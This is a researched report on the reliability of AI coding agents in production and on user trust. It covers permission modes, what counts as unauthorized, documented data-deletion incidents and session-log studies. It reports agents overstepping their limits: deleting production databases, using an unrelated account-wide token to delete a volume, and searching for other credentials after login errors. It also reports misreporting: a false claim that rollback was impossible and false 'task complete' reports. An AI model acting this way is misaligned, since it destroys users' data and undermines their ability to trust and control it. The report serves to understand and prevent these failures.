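# Reliability of autonomous AI coding agents in production work, and user trust after unauthorized actions

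## Coding agents, production systems and the meaning of an unauthorized action

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It proposes a command, a file edit or a call to an online service, receives the result, and continues until it has nothing more to propose. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Google's Gemini CLI and the Cursor editor all work this way. Developers use them to write and repair programs, and increasingly to operate the live systems on which those programs run, where mistakes do more damage. In 2025 a Replit agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, one of the opening examples in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which an agent working on a test copy of a system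 deleted the real database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. People usually describe both agents as having acted without authorization, but that phrase covers several different things, and any estimate of how often it happens depends on which of them one counts.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one request through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Codex places the request after general instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder it is working in, then sends all of this to the model. The model replies with a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents.

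The model cannot run anything itself. The software around it, known as the harness, runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the full text back to the model. With the file's contents now in the text, the model can request an edit. The harness makes the edit and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user, such as a question or a statement that it has added the diagram. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls before the user hears anything.

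The harness handles each action the model proposes before it takes effect, so it is the natural place to stop and ask the user for authorization. Any limits the user has set reach the model as text in a prompt that keeps growing. When the text gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Permission modes*, warns that this can remove a limit the user stated earlier.

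### From confirming every action to full autonomy

How often the harness asks for approval is configurable. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes between two easily confused controls. A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, such as which folders they can change and whether they can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A tight sandbox can keep an agent fairly harmless even if it never asks, but an agent that asks often can still do great damage if the user approves its requests without reading them.

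| Setting | Product | What goes ahead without a question to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code | Little beyond reading; most edits, shell commands and network access need a yes |
| acceptEdits | Claude Code | File edits inside the project folder, and common file commands there, deletion included |
| on-request, with workspace-write | Codex | Routine work inside the sandbox; the agent asks before leaving it |
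| auto | Claude Code | Most actions that a second model, the classifier, does not block |
| never, with danger-full-access | Codex | Everything, with no sandbox |
| bypassPermissions | Claude Code | Nearly everything; a few commands, such as deleting the home directory, still bring up a prompt |

In August 2026 Anthropic moved the default for most individual and team subscribers further down this table, to auto mode, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. The announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

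### Production, staging and what can be undone

Production is the live system, including the website customers are using and the database that holds their real orders. Staging is a copy where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. Deleting every order in staging wastes an afternoon, while doing so in production can close a business for the day. The two commands may differ only in an address or a name.

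In practice, staging and production are separated mostly by credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to a service, and its scope is what the service then lets the program do. That can range from reading a single database to deleting anything in the company's account. A coding agent commonly runs with whatever credentials its developer has on the machine. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, use the term "effective authority" for what an agent can actually cause, given its combined tools, credentials, network access and enforced controls. An agent working on a small staging task may have effective authority over all of production.

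A mistake can be undone if the system can be rolled back, or returned to an earlier state. This is easy with code because developers keep it in version control, a system that stores past versions. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without review. A customer database has no such history unless someone sets one up. It needs backups, which are separate copies, and they help only if they are recent and survive the accident. At PocketOS, the deletion also erased backups.

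"Blast radius" is the usual term for how much damage one mistaken action can do and how hard that damage is to undo. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for harm on a ten-point scale, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7, and an irreversible company-wide disaster, such as leaking all of a firm's source code, at 10.

### What "unauthorized" can mean

An action is unauthorized if the user forbade it or never permitted it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the agent's credentials allowed it. This definition covers three situations that require different evidence.

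The plainest kind of unauthorized action is one that breaks an explicit instruction. For example, a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send its changes to the shared copy of the project, and the agent pushes anyway. The transcript is enough to show that the action was unauthorized. Claude Code's classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block the action until the user withdraws it, even if the agent decides that some condition for going ahead has been met. Because the instruction can drop out of the transcript, Anthropic recommends that anyone who wants a guarantee use a deny rule, which the harness stores outside the conversation.

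Most requests contain no prohibitions, so the question is whether the agent exceeded a scope that the user left implicit. Courts have long faced this problem with human agents. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law on people who act for others, an agent has authority to take action "designated or implied" in what the principal communicates. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses this wording, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes implied authority as covering what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. A casebook on Open Casebook gives the example of a brake repair, where the mechanic needs no separate permission to pick up a particular socket and turn it counterclockwise, but the request doesn't cover opening a laboratory for new braking technology.

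It can be hard to tell whether a coding agent's action was authorized. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were plainly trash. A third, `.env.old`, looked stale but held the only copy of the credentials for a production system, and three of the four agents deleted it. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorization rather than capability, which seems right, since the agents did tidy the folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

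Requests like these are underspecified. Ji and colleagues distinguish requests that leave unclear which operation the user wants, which object it should affect, or how broad or destructive it is allowed to be. "Cancel my job", another request from Anthropic's log, specifies the operation but not which job to cancel. The agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

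An agent can also use a permission for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes the underlying idea from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel: delegated power lets a trustee do more than the trustee is allowed to do with it. For example, a house-sitter who is given a key to water the plants could also use it to hold a party. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Any token it found might have worked, but someone had presumably issued it for a different job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's ability to call a service from the authorization of a particular call for a particular task, and finds that many systems state good policies but have no mechanism to check each call against them.

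These categories overlap. An agent that deletes production data during a staging task, using a token it came across, has both exceeded the implied scope and repurposed a permission. If the user had also told it to leave production alone, it has broken an instruction too. The categories are still worth separating because each is established differently. A transcript is enough to show that an agent broke an instruction. Showing that it exceeded the implied scope takes a judgment about what a reasonable reader would have understood. Showing that it repurposed a permission requires knowing why the credential existed, which is often not recorded anywhere near the session.

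The legal comparison helps with scope but should not be extended to liability. As the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal points out, a program has no legal capacity to hold authority, so the party that might exceed it is the software's provider. The word "reasonably" also poses a difficulty. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that even a check placed directly before an action only estimates the user's intent. A system can correctly judge whether the action follows the rules on budgets, files and tools and still be wrong about what the user intended.

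The sources disagree about how much permission an agent can infer from a request. Anthropic's classifier uses a strict default that treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Telling the agent "you can force-push", a command that overwrites shared history, is not enough unless the user also names the branch. Agency law is more permissive and would let a sensible assistant fill in gaps. Salomon and colleagues take a position between the two. In their account, the evidence about a task may support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and an unknown calls for review but is not automatically a violation. A strict default suits a safety check, where a needless block requires only one retry, but using it to count violations would label a good deal of ordinary helpfulness as misconduct.

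### Two dropped tables

Salomon and colleagues report a case that challenges all of this. Three developers on one team had turned off per-command approvals for their coding agents because the confirmations slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for the production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table and all its data, against production systems.

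Each table was a temporary scratch table that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild, so the cases resemble the Replit incident only when those details are left out. Reviewers checked the agents' settings, session records and database logs. They judged both actions authorized and harmless, and found that no production data had been lost.

The account mentions no instruction that the agents broke. The deletions also seem to fall within the implied scope, since they matched the work the agents were doing. It is less clear whether they fit the purpose of the permission. The agents inherited production access from the developers' machines, and Salomon and colleagues note that having the ability "would not settle" whether anyone had authorized its use. Their example record for the case would include whether the developer explicitly asked for such a command in production, which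 the published account omits. Reviewers who knew what the developers intended could still judge the case without that fact. Claude Code's default rules might well have blocked the same commands, because they stop an agent from destroying a stored resource that it did not create in the session and that the user did not name.

The arrangement was dangerous even though the actions were authorized and the outcome was harmless. The set-up had no check to distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so the next task might have ended differently under identical settings. The case also shows why counting destructive commands in production is a poor way to measure unauthorized actions. A search of the logs would return two such commands here, and neither was a violation.

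The evidence for this case is thin. The underlying records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the review, and the authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells security technology for coding agents. They offer the case as an illustration and make no claim about how common such events are, but it is good enough for testing a definition.

### Capability and reliability, trust and reliance

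Capability is what an agent can accomplish, and benchmarks usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the agent behaves, and how severe its failures are. Suppose two agents each complete 80 tasks out of 100, and one fails the same 20 every time while the other fails a different 20 on each run. They have the same capability score, but only the first is easy to work with, because a developer soon learns which tasks not to give it.

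Rabanser and colleagues, borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety, by which they mean limits on the severity of failures. None of these follows from a high success rate. Their safety score keeps frequency and severity as separate terms before combining them:

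safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a low-harm violation to 1 for a high-harm one. An agent that commits a low-harm violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-harm violation in 1% of tasks. Few people running a payroll database would consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare catastrophes, and this example suggests that the safety score has some of the same problem. Anyone deciding about production access should want to see both the violation rate and the severity.

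Users' trust in an agent is their willingness to accept the risk of its mistakes, while their reliance is how much they actually leave to it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. These figures measure reliance, which could reflect confidence or the fatigue of answering dozens of prompts a day. Anthropic leans toward fatigue, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which is hard to reconcile with blanket confidence. Reliance can also grow without any change in trust when a vendor changes the default.

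Studies of coding agents need to measure how often agents overstep, how much harm results, and what users do afterwards. Measuring frequency requires a count of all the sessions in which nothing went wrong and a stated rule for deciding which actions a request implicitly authorizes. The harm depends on what the agent could access and what had been backed up. Users' behavior matters because a developer who says they no longer trust the agent may still use it the next day with the same credentials on the machine.

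## Documented incidents of coding agents destroying data

Most of what the public knows about coding agents destroying data comes from the people who lost it. They post an account on X or Reddit within a day or two, reporters write it up, and sometimes the company that made or hosted the software responds. Hardly anyone publishes the full session transcript, which would show what the user asked for and what the agent did. The Replit and PocketOS cases are better documented than most because executives at the companies involved replied publicly and conceded some of the facts. Even so, some of the most repeated details come only from text the agent generated afterwards.

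### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes, runs and hosts it. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. According to the technology news site The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

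Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which rules out any change to the live system. On 18 July he wrote on X that Replit's agent had deleted the entire database anyway. Five days later, Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the complaints about the freeze and promised a planning-only mode in which the agent could not change the code.

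The obstacle the agent had met is much less certain. Its later messages referred to empty results from database queries and to "panicking" in response. Data might have gone missing, or the queries might have searched the wrong place, and the published record doesn't show which. It also omits the steps between the empty results and the deletion. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

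The permission that allowed the deletion is better sourced. Masad wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, that this should never be possible, and that Replit had begun automatically separating development and production databases. Until then, an agent working on the development version of a program could change the live version's data without having to find a password or get around a control.

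Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent told him that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually. Masad said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack criticizes Lemkin for not having read the company's introductory documentation, which describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. That is a little harsh, since the passage The Stack quotes says that a rollback affects the user's "development environment", and a reader could reasonably wonder whether that included live data. Still, the agent's answer was wrong, and Lemkin might have abandoned recoverable data if he had acted on it. He told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

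The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for what it calls a pet project, built quickly to test Replit's abilities. That description is hard to reconcile with the agent's own message, which referred to destroying "months of work".

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, covers roughly the first 30 hours of the incident. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account and was published a few days later, when the data had been recovered.

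On Friday 24 April, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing what Crane calls a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. This required access to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the service commands. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent one `volumeDelete` request. The volume held PocketOS's production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway confirms that it received the request, that the request used a token stored on the user's machine, and that the volume was a production volume. Only Crane reports the credential mismatch and the agent's reason for thinking that a deletion would fix it.

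Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he had no idea it could do anything else. He also complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing narrower kinds such as tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the token the agent obtained had access to the whole account and that Railway's set-up process made the broadest option the easiest to choose. Both agree that the API deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

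The agent was working under written rules, but it is less clear which of them it broke. In a message after the deletion, it quoted a rule, in capitals, against guessing, and another against running destructive commands in git (the standard version-control program) unless the user asks for them. Crane says the wording matches Cursor's general instructions and his own project's rules. Read literally, the git rule does not cover storage volumes, and the agent applied it to them by analogy. The stronger reasons for calling the deletion unauthorized are that nobody had asked for it and that the token was meant for managing domains.

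Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether the deleted volume served both staging and production or only production. In its message, the agent attributed the error to assuming that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared a volume. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News took this to mean that they did share one, and argued that a human could easily have made the same mistake. But the agent may instead have used the identifier of a separate production volume.

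#### What PocketOS lost and when it came back

Crane wrote in his post that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. After he restored it, the reservations and customer sign-ups from those three months were missing. On Saturday, people were arriving at rental desks to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, the payment processor, for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database.

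Railway later recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Crane gave the same figure.

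Most of the apparent conflict therefore arises because the accounts were written at different times. Crane's account of lost reservations was accurate when he wrote it and out of date by Monday, but copies of the early version persist. The machine-written summary in the OECD's public AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists "significant data loss" among the consequences.

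Some differences remain. The 30 minutes began with the conversation between the two executives, about two days after the deletion. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out", but in his original post Crane quoted a reply from Cooper on the subject and, further down, complained that Cooper had not responded publicly.

What happened to the backups is also less clear than either side suggests. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that the company separately keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. He does not say which copy the data came from. The safest reading is that the agent's request left PocketOS unable to reach any recent copy by itself, but Railway still could. Railway says the recovery was complete,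 while Crane has said publicly only that the data are back.

### Clean-ups that reached the wrong files

In both cases the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. More often, the user asks the agent to tidy or move files, and it does so in the wrong place.

In an early example from July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost files that Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to move from one folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name as the last and overwrote it.

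On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes the listed files and folders without a confirmation prompt. The first three items are folders inside the project, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds their documents, desktop and saved passwords. Docker, which sells tools for running software in isolation, later retold the story as a cautionary tale.

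In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files while making a series of repairs to a developer's software for analyzing historical stock-options data. Most of the repairs went well, but one involved rebuilding a test environment, and the project contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live working files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, a clean-up script that the agent had written deleted the files. The script ran for 103 seconds and also damaged the project's git history, which was stored alongside them. There was apparently no copy on a remote server.

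Claude Code also destroyed the live set-up of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses in data work. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the accident in March 2026. The agent had run a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written configuration. The command removed the production database and its automatic snapshots along with the rest of the set-up. It instantly erased 2.5 years of records, as stated in the headline reposted by NewMaxx (2026) in *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Amazon's support staff restored the database about a day later.

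Newer models still make these mistakes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the title quotes the agent: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The same model wiped a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to two clashing variables.

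The most recent case, from November 2026, involved teaching materials rather than code or a production system. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

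Users sometimes approve the action that destroys their data. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) asked Claude Code to remove one stale worktree, a separate working copy of a project. The agent suggested a wider clean-up, which Gaubert approved with little scrutiny, and it deleted all 29 of his worktrees, along with any changes he had not yet saved to version control. The deletion is hard to call unauthorized, although he plainly did not want it.

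### Incidents with a disputed cause

Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" after engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let it change a system in mid-December 2025. A 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to the news site GeekWire's summary. A senior AWS employee described the outages linked to AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

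Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action.

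These accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The body of Amazon's statement disputes that Kiro's deletion of the environment was the cause, but never denies that the deletion happened. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it changes anything, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The two versions are compatible because the agent chose a drastic step that a badly configured role allowed.

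Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one recent incident had involved AI tools and again blamed user error.

In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, disappeared weeks before broadcast. Sources at the newspaper Aftonbladet said that an AI agent with access to the production server, which held the program's files, had deleted it. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, nobody has reported what the agent was there to do. The backup system had failed and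 no copy of the edit remained, so the producers had to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived. The incident is weak evidence about coding agents because the AI agent may not have been a coding agent and may not have caused the loss.

Users can also blame the software too readily. In March 2026 a Claude Code user complained that the program was discarding unsaved work every ten minutes by resetting the project to the version on the server. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, relayed the evidence, which looked strong: more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals, a live reproduction, and a check that no outside git program was running. A commenter called Jarred, who had looked into it, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code contains no code that issues such a reset. He thought the user had most likely set up a recurring prompt telling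 the agent to refresh the project. If so, the log entries were genuine, but the agent was following an instruction that the user had forgotten or misjudged.

### What recurs and what differs

The PocketOS incident suggests a causal chain in which an obstacle blocks the task, the agent guesses what its fix should target, a broad credential permits the action, and the same command can also delete the backups. The other incidents fit this chain only partly.

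| Case | What blocked the task | Mistake about the target | Access that allowed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Empty queries, by the agent's account | Unknown | No barrier between development and production | The data, which Lemkin recovered by hand |
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch | Took the deletion to affect staging only, by the agent's account | Account-wide token in an unrelated file | All the data, according to Railway |
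| Home directory, December 2025 | Nothing reported | `~/` at the end of a list of project folders | The user's own file permissions | Unknown |
| 48,000 files | Nothing reported | Treated links as ordinary folders | The user's own file permissions | Neither the deleted files nor the git history, as far as reports go |
| AWS and Kiro | Unknown | None reported | Operator's role, wider than expected | No report of lost data |
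| Television edit | Unknown | Unknown | Access to the server, if an agent was responsible | Raw footage |

The agent had broad access in every incident in the table, but this doesn't show that broad access leads to more accidents than narrow access, plausible as that is. An agent without permission to delete something can't delete it, so its attempt is unlikely to be reported. More tellingly, in several cases the people in charge did not know what the agent could do. In Salomon and colleagues' terms, its effective authority was larger than its owner believed. Crane thought the token was for managing domains, Masad said that what happened at Replit should never have been possible, and Amazon's engineers had granted more access than they realized.

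Only some of these incidents began with the agent hitting an obstacle. The PocketOS agent did, and so did the Replit agent if its own account is true. The clean-up accidents required no obstacle, because deletion was already part of the job and the agent misjudged what it was supposed to delete. A rule against deleting anything the user has not asked to delete would clearly cover the PocketOS request. It would help less in the case of the developer who had asked for a clean-up, because the agent could interpret its instructions as covering the command.

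Errors about the target also differ in how easy they are to spot. In the junction case, the path was visible but led somewhere unexpected, and a careful person reading the script might have missed the problem. The stray `~/` was visible in the command. At PocketOS, the identifier was a string of letters and digits that didn't indicate what the volume held.

Recovery depended heavily on having a copy that the command did not reach. Baude recovered the notes through Dropbox, and hosting companies restored data for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club after the customers' own backups or snapshots were gone. The developer with the damaged git history kept that history in the same folder as the files, which protects against a bad edit but not against deletion of the whole folder.

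### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

The Replit and PocketOS stories spread partly because of what the agents wrote afterwards. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Cursor's agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and then listed them. Crane presents this as an admission, "the agent on the record, in writing". Fadilpašić's (2026) article on the 48,000 files, *'I broke something'*, takes its headline from a similar apology.

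An agent's explanation of why it deleted a database is poor evidence of its motive. When a user asks for an explanation, the harness sends the question to the model with the rest of the session, as with any request, and the model generates a reply that fits that context. The context includes the rules, the delete command, the result and a question from an upset user who assumes that something went badly wrong. An apology that goes through the rules one by one fits very well, whether or not the model gave those rules any weight before the deletion. The harness keeps no separate record of motives for the model to consult.

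Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that earlier studies have found agents telling users what will please them. A Hacker News commenter noticed that the PocketOS message opens by quoting the instruction never to guess. The message then describes the whole accident as a series of guesses, so its main theme may come as much from the prompt's wording as from what happened. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to treat some details of the case with caution because a chatbot had supplied them.

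Parts of a confession may still be true, and some can be checked. Crane knows whether he asked for a deletion, and the session log would record whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first. The agent's claim that it assumed the deletion would stay within staging is harder to check because it describes a belief. The best evidence would be what the agent wrote before it sent the request, when nobody had accused it of anything, but Crane's post quotes none of that. The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" is hard to check for the same reason, and that agent also made a factual error about the rollback.

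The Reddit user whose home directory was deleted got a more useful explanation. Claude read the command log and pointed to the `~/` at the end of one command. It referred to "the Claude Code instance" in the third person, so the explanation probably came from a separate session that had not run the command. That hardly matters, since anyone with the log can see the `~/`. Claude also wrote that the agent included the home directory "accidentally", but the log doesn't show whether it was an accident.

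A model's confession can still suggest what to investigate, because the model writing it can read the transcript and probably shares the tendencies of the model that acted. An investigator at PocketOS would therefore do well to check whether staging and production shared a volume. The confession's explanation remains a hypothesis until someone has checked it.

### What case reports can establish

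The April 2026 case shows that an agent on a staging task can search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete a production volume, which a developer might previously have doubted. Railway has confirmed the token, the request and the missing delay, so this holds even if the agent's explanation is entirely invented. Other companies can check their own systems for the same weaknesses.

Counting these incidents can't show how often agents destroy data, because people don't publicize sessions that end without harm. Crane's post, by contrast, had more than 6.8 million views within days. In the case Salomon and colleagues describe, agents dropped two scratch tables, and outsiders would never have heard about it without a security review. Serious incidents can also stay hidden. The Kiro outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

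The volume of coverage is not very informative either. SC Media UK's account of the 48,000 files cites TechRadar, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Several articles in at least two languages therefore describe one event, based on one anonymous person's account. Claude is also involved in most of the cases above, which may be because it is more careless than other agents, because more people use it, or because reporters have learned to look for incidents involving it.

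## What session logs, shipped code and incident counts show

Session logs, unlike incident reports, include sessions in which nothing went wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. They found 11 episodes in which an agent did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,870 sessions. Though shaky, this is probably the best public estimate of how often coding agents do serious harm.

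### Finding failures through developers' complaints

Most of the sessions (14,789) come from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding agent as text files in the project folder. The developers had published those files on GitHub along with their code. The other 5,785 come from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues introduced in *SWE-chat* (2026). Developers join it by installing Entire.io, a tool that logs agent sessions and links them to the resulting code. About 12,200 of the combined sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and about 8,300 took place on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

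Tang and colleagues searched the logs for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that is visible in the log because the developer objects or corrects the agent. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, since a complaint may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction. It recorded each breakdown it found with supporting quotations, producing 29,896 records. The same model then checked each record against its quotations and rejected almost half, leaving 16,118 episodes.

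About 15% of the rejected records, or roughly 2,060, contained criticism of an agent for doing something nobody had requested, in a session where the developer never complained about it. The final set contains about 1,640 episodes of overreach, so requiring a developer to object removed more candidates of this kind than it let through. The requirement is reasonable because silence often means that the developer was happy with the extra work, but the count can also miss cases where the developer didn't notice that an agent had exceeded its scope.

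The count looks sound within that definition. Two human annotators read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be real breakdowns. They also read 30 full sessions to see what the model had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average.

### What the developers objected to

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
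| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, and the columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. That works out to about three broken constraints per ten sessions, one false self-report per six, and one case of overreach per 13.

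Most of the constraints that agents broke had little at stake. Agents kept asking for confirmation after a developer had told them to stop, or ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list. One developer wanted to allow empty values in a single database column, and the agent expanded this small change into a full migration. In the most serious cases, agents ran destructive commands against cloud infrastructure. All of these count equally toward the 38%, so that figure is not a rate of dangerous disobedience.

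Tang and colleagues found two recurring patterns of overreach, in which agents treated a question as permission to edit or a narrow task as permission for a wider one. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the proportions of the slides, when the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Developers were more likely to fix the problem themselves after overreach than after any other kind of failure, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing a rollback.

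An agent's false claim that a task is done seems to deserve more weight than its severity label gives it, because it takes away the developer's reason to check. False self-reports are labeled mild because a wrong statement does no damage by itself. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

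Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49% of the visible fixes came only after the developer pushed back, and that agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. These figures are limited evidence of how often agents correct their own mistakes. An episode enters the data only if a developer objects, so an agent that notices and promptly repairs its own mistake will usually leave no episode. The logs also show a clear resolution in fewer than one episode in ten.

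### Editors, the command line and the trend over time

Broken constraints made up a larger share of failures for command-line agents than for agents in editors, and faulty code made up a smaller share. Among episodes that caused damage, 7.82% on the command line affected systems outside the project, such as a deployment or a remote server, compared with 1.60% in editors. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of work people give command-line agents, including deployment and calls to outside services.

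The command line had fewer episodes per developer message than editors did (0.051 against 0.132). But developers on the command line tend to hand over larger pieces of work and have longer exchanges, and the agents and tasks differ too. These rates therefore don't show that switching between an editor and a terminal would change how an agent behaves.

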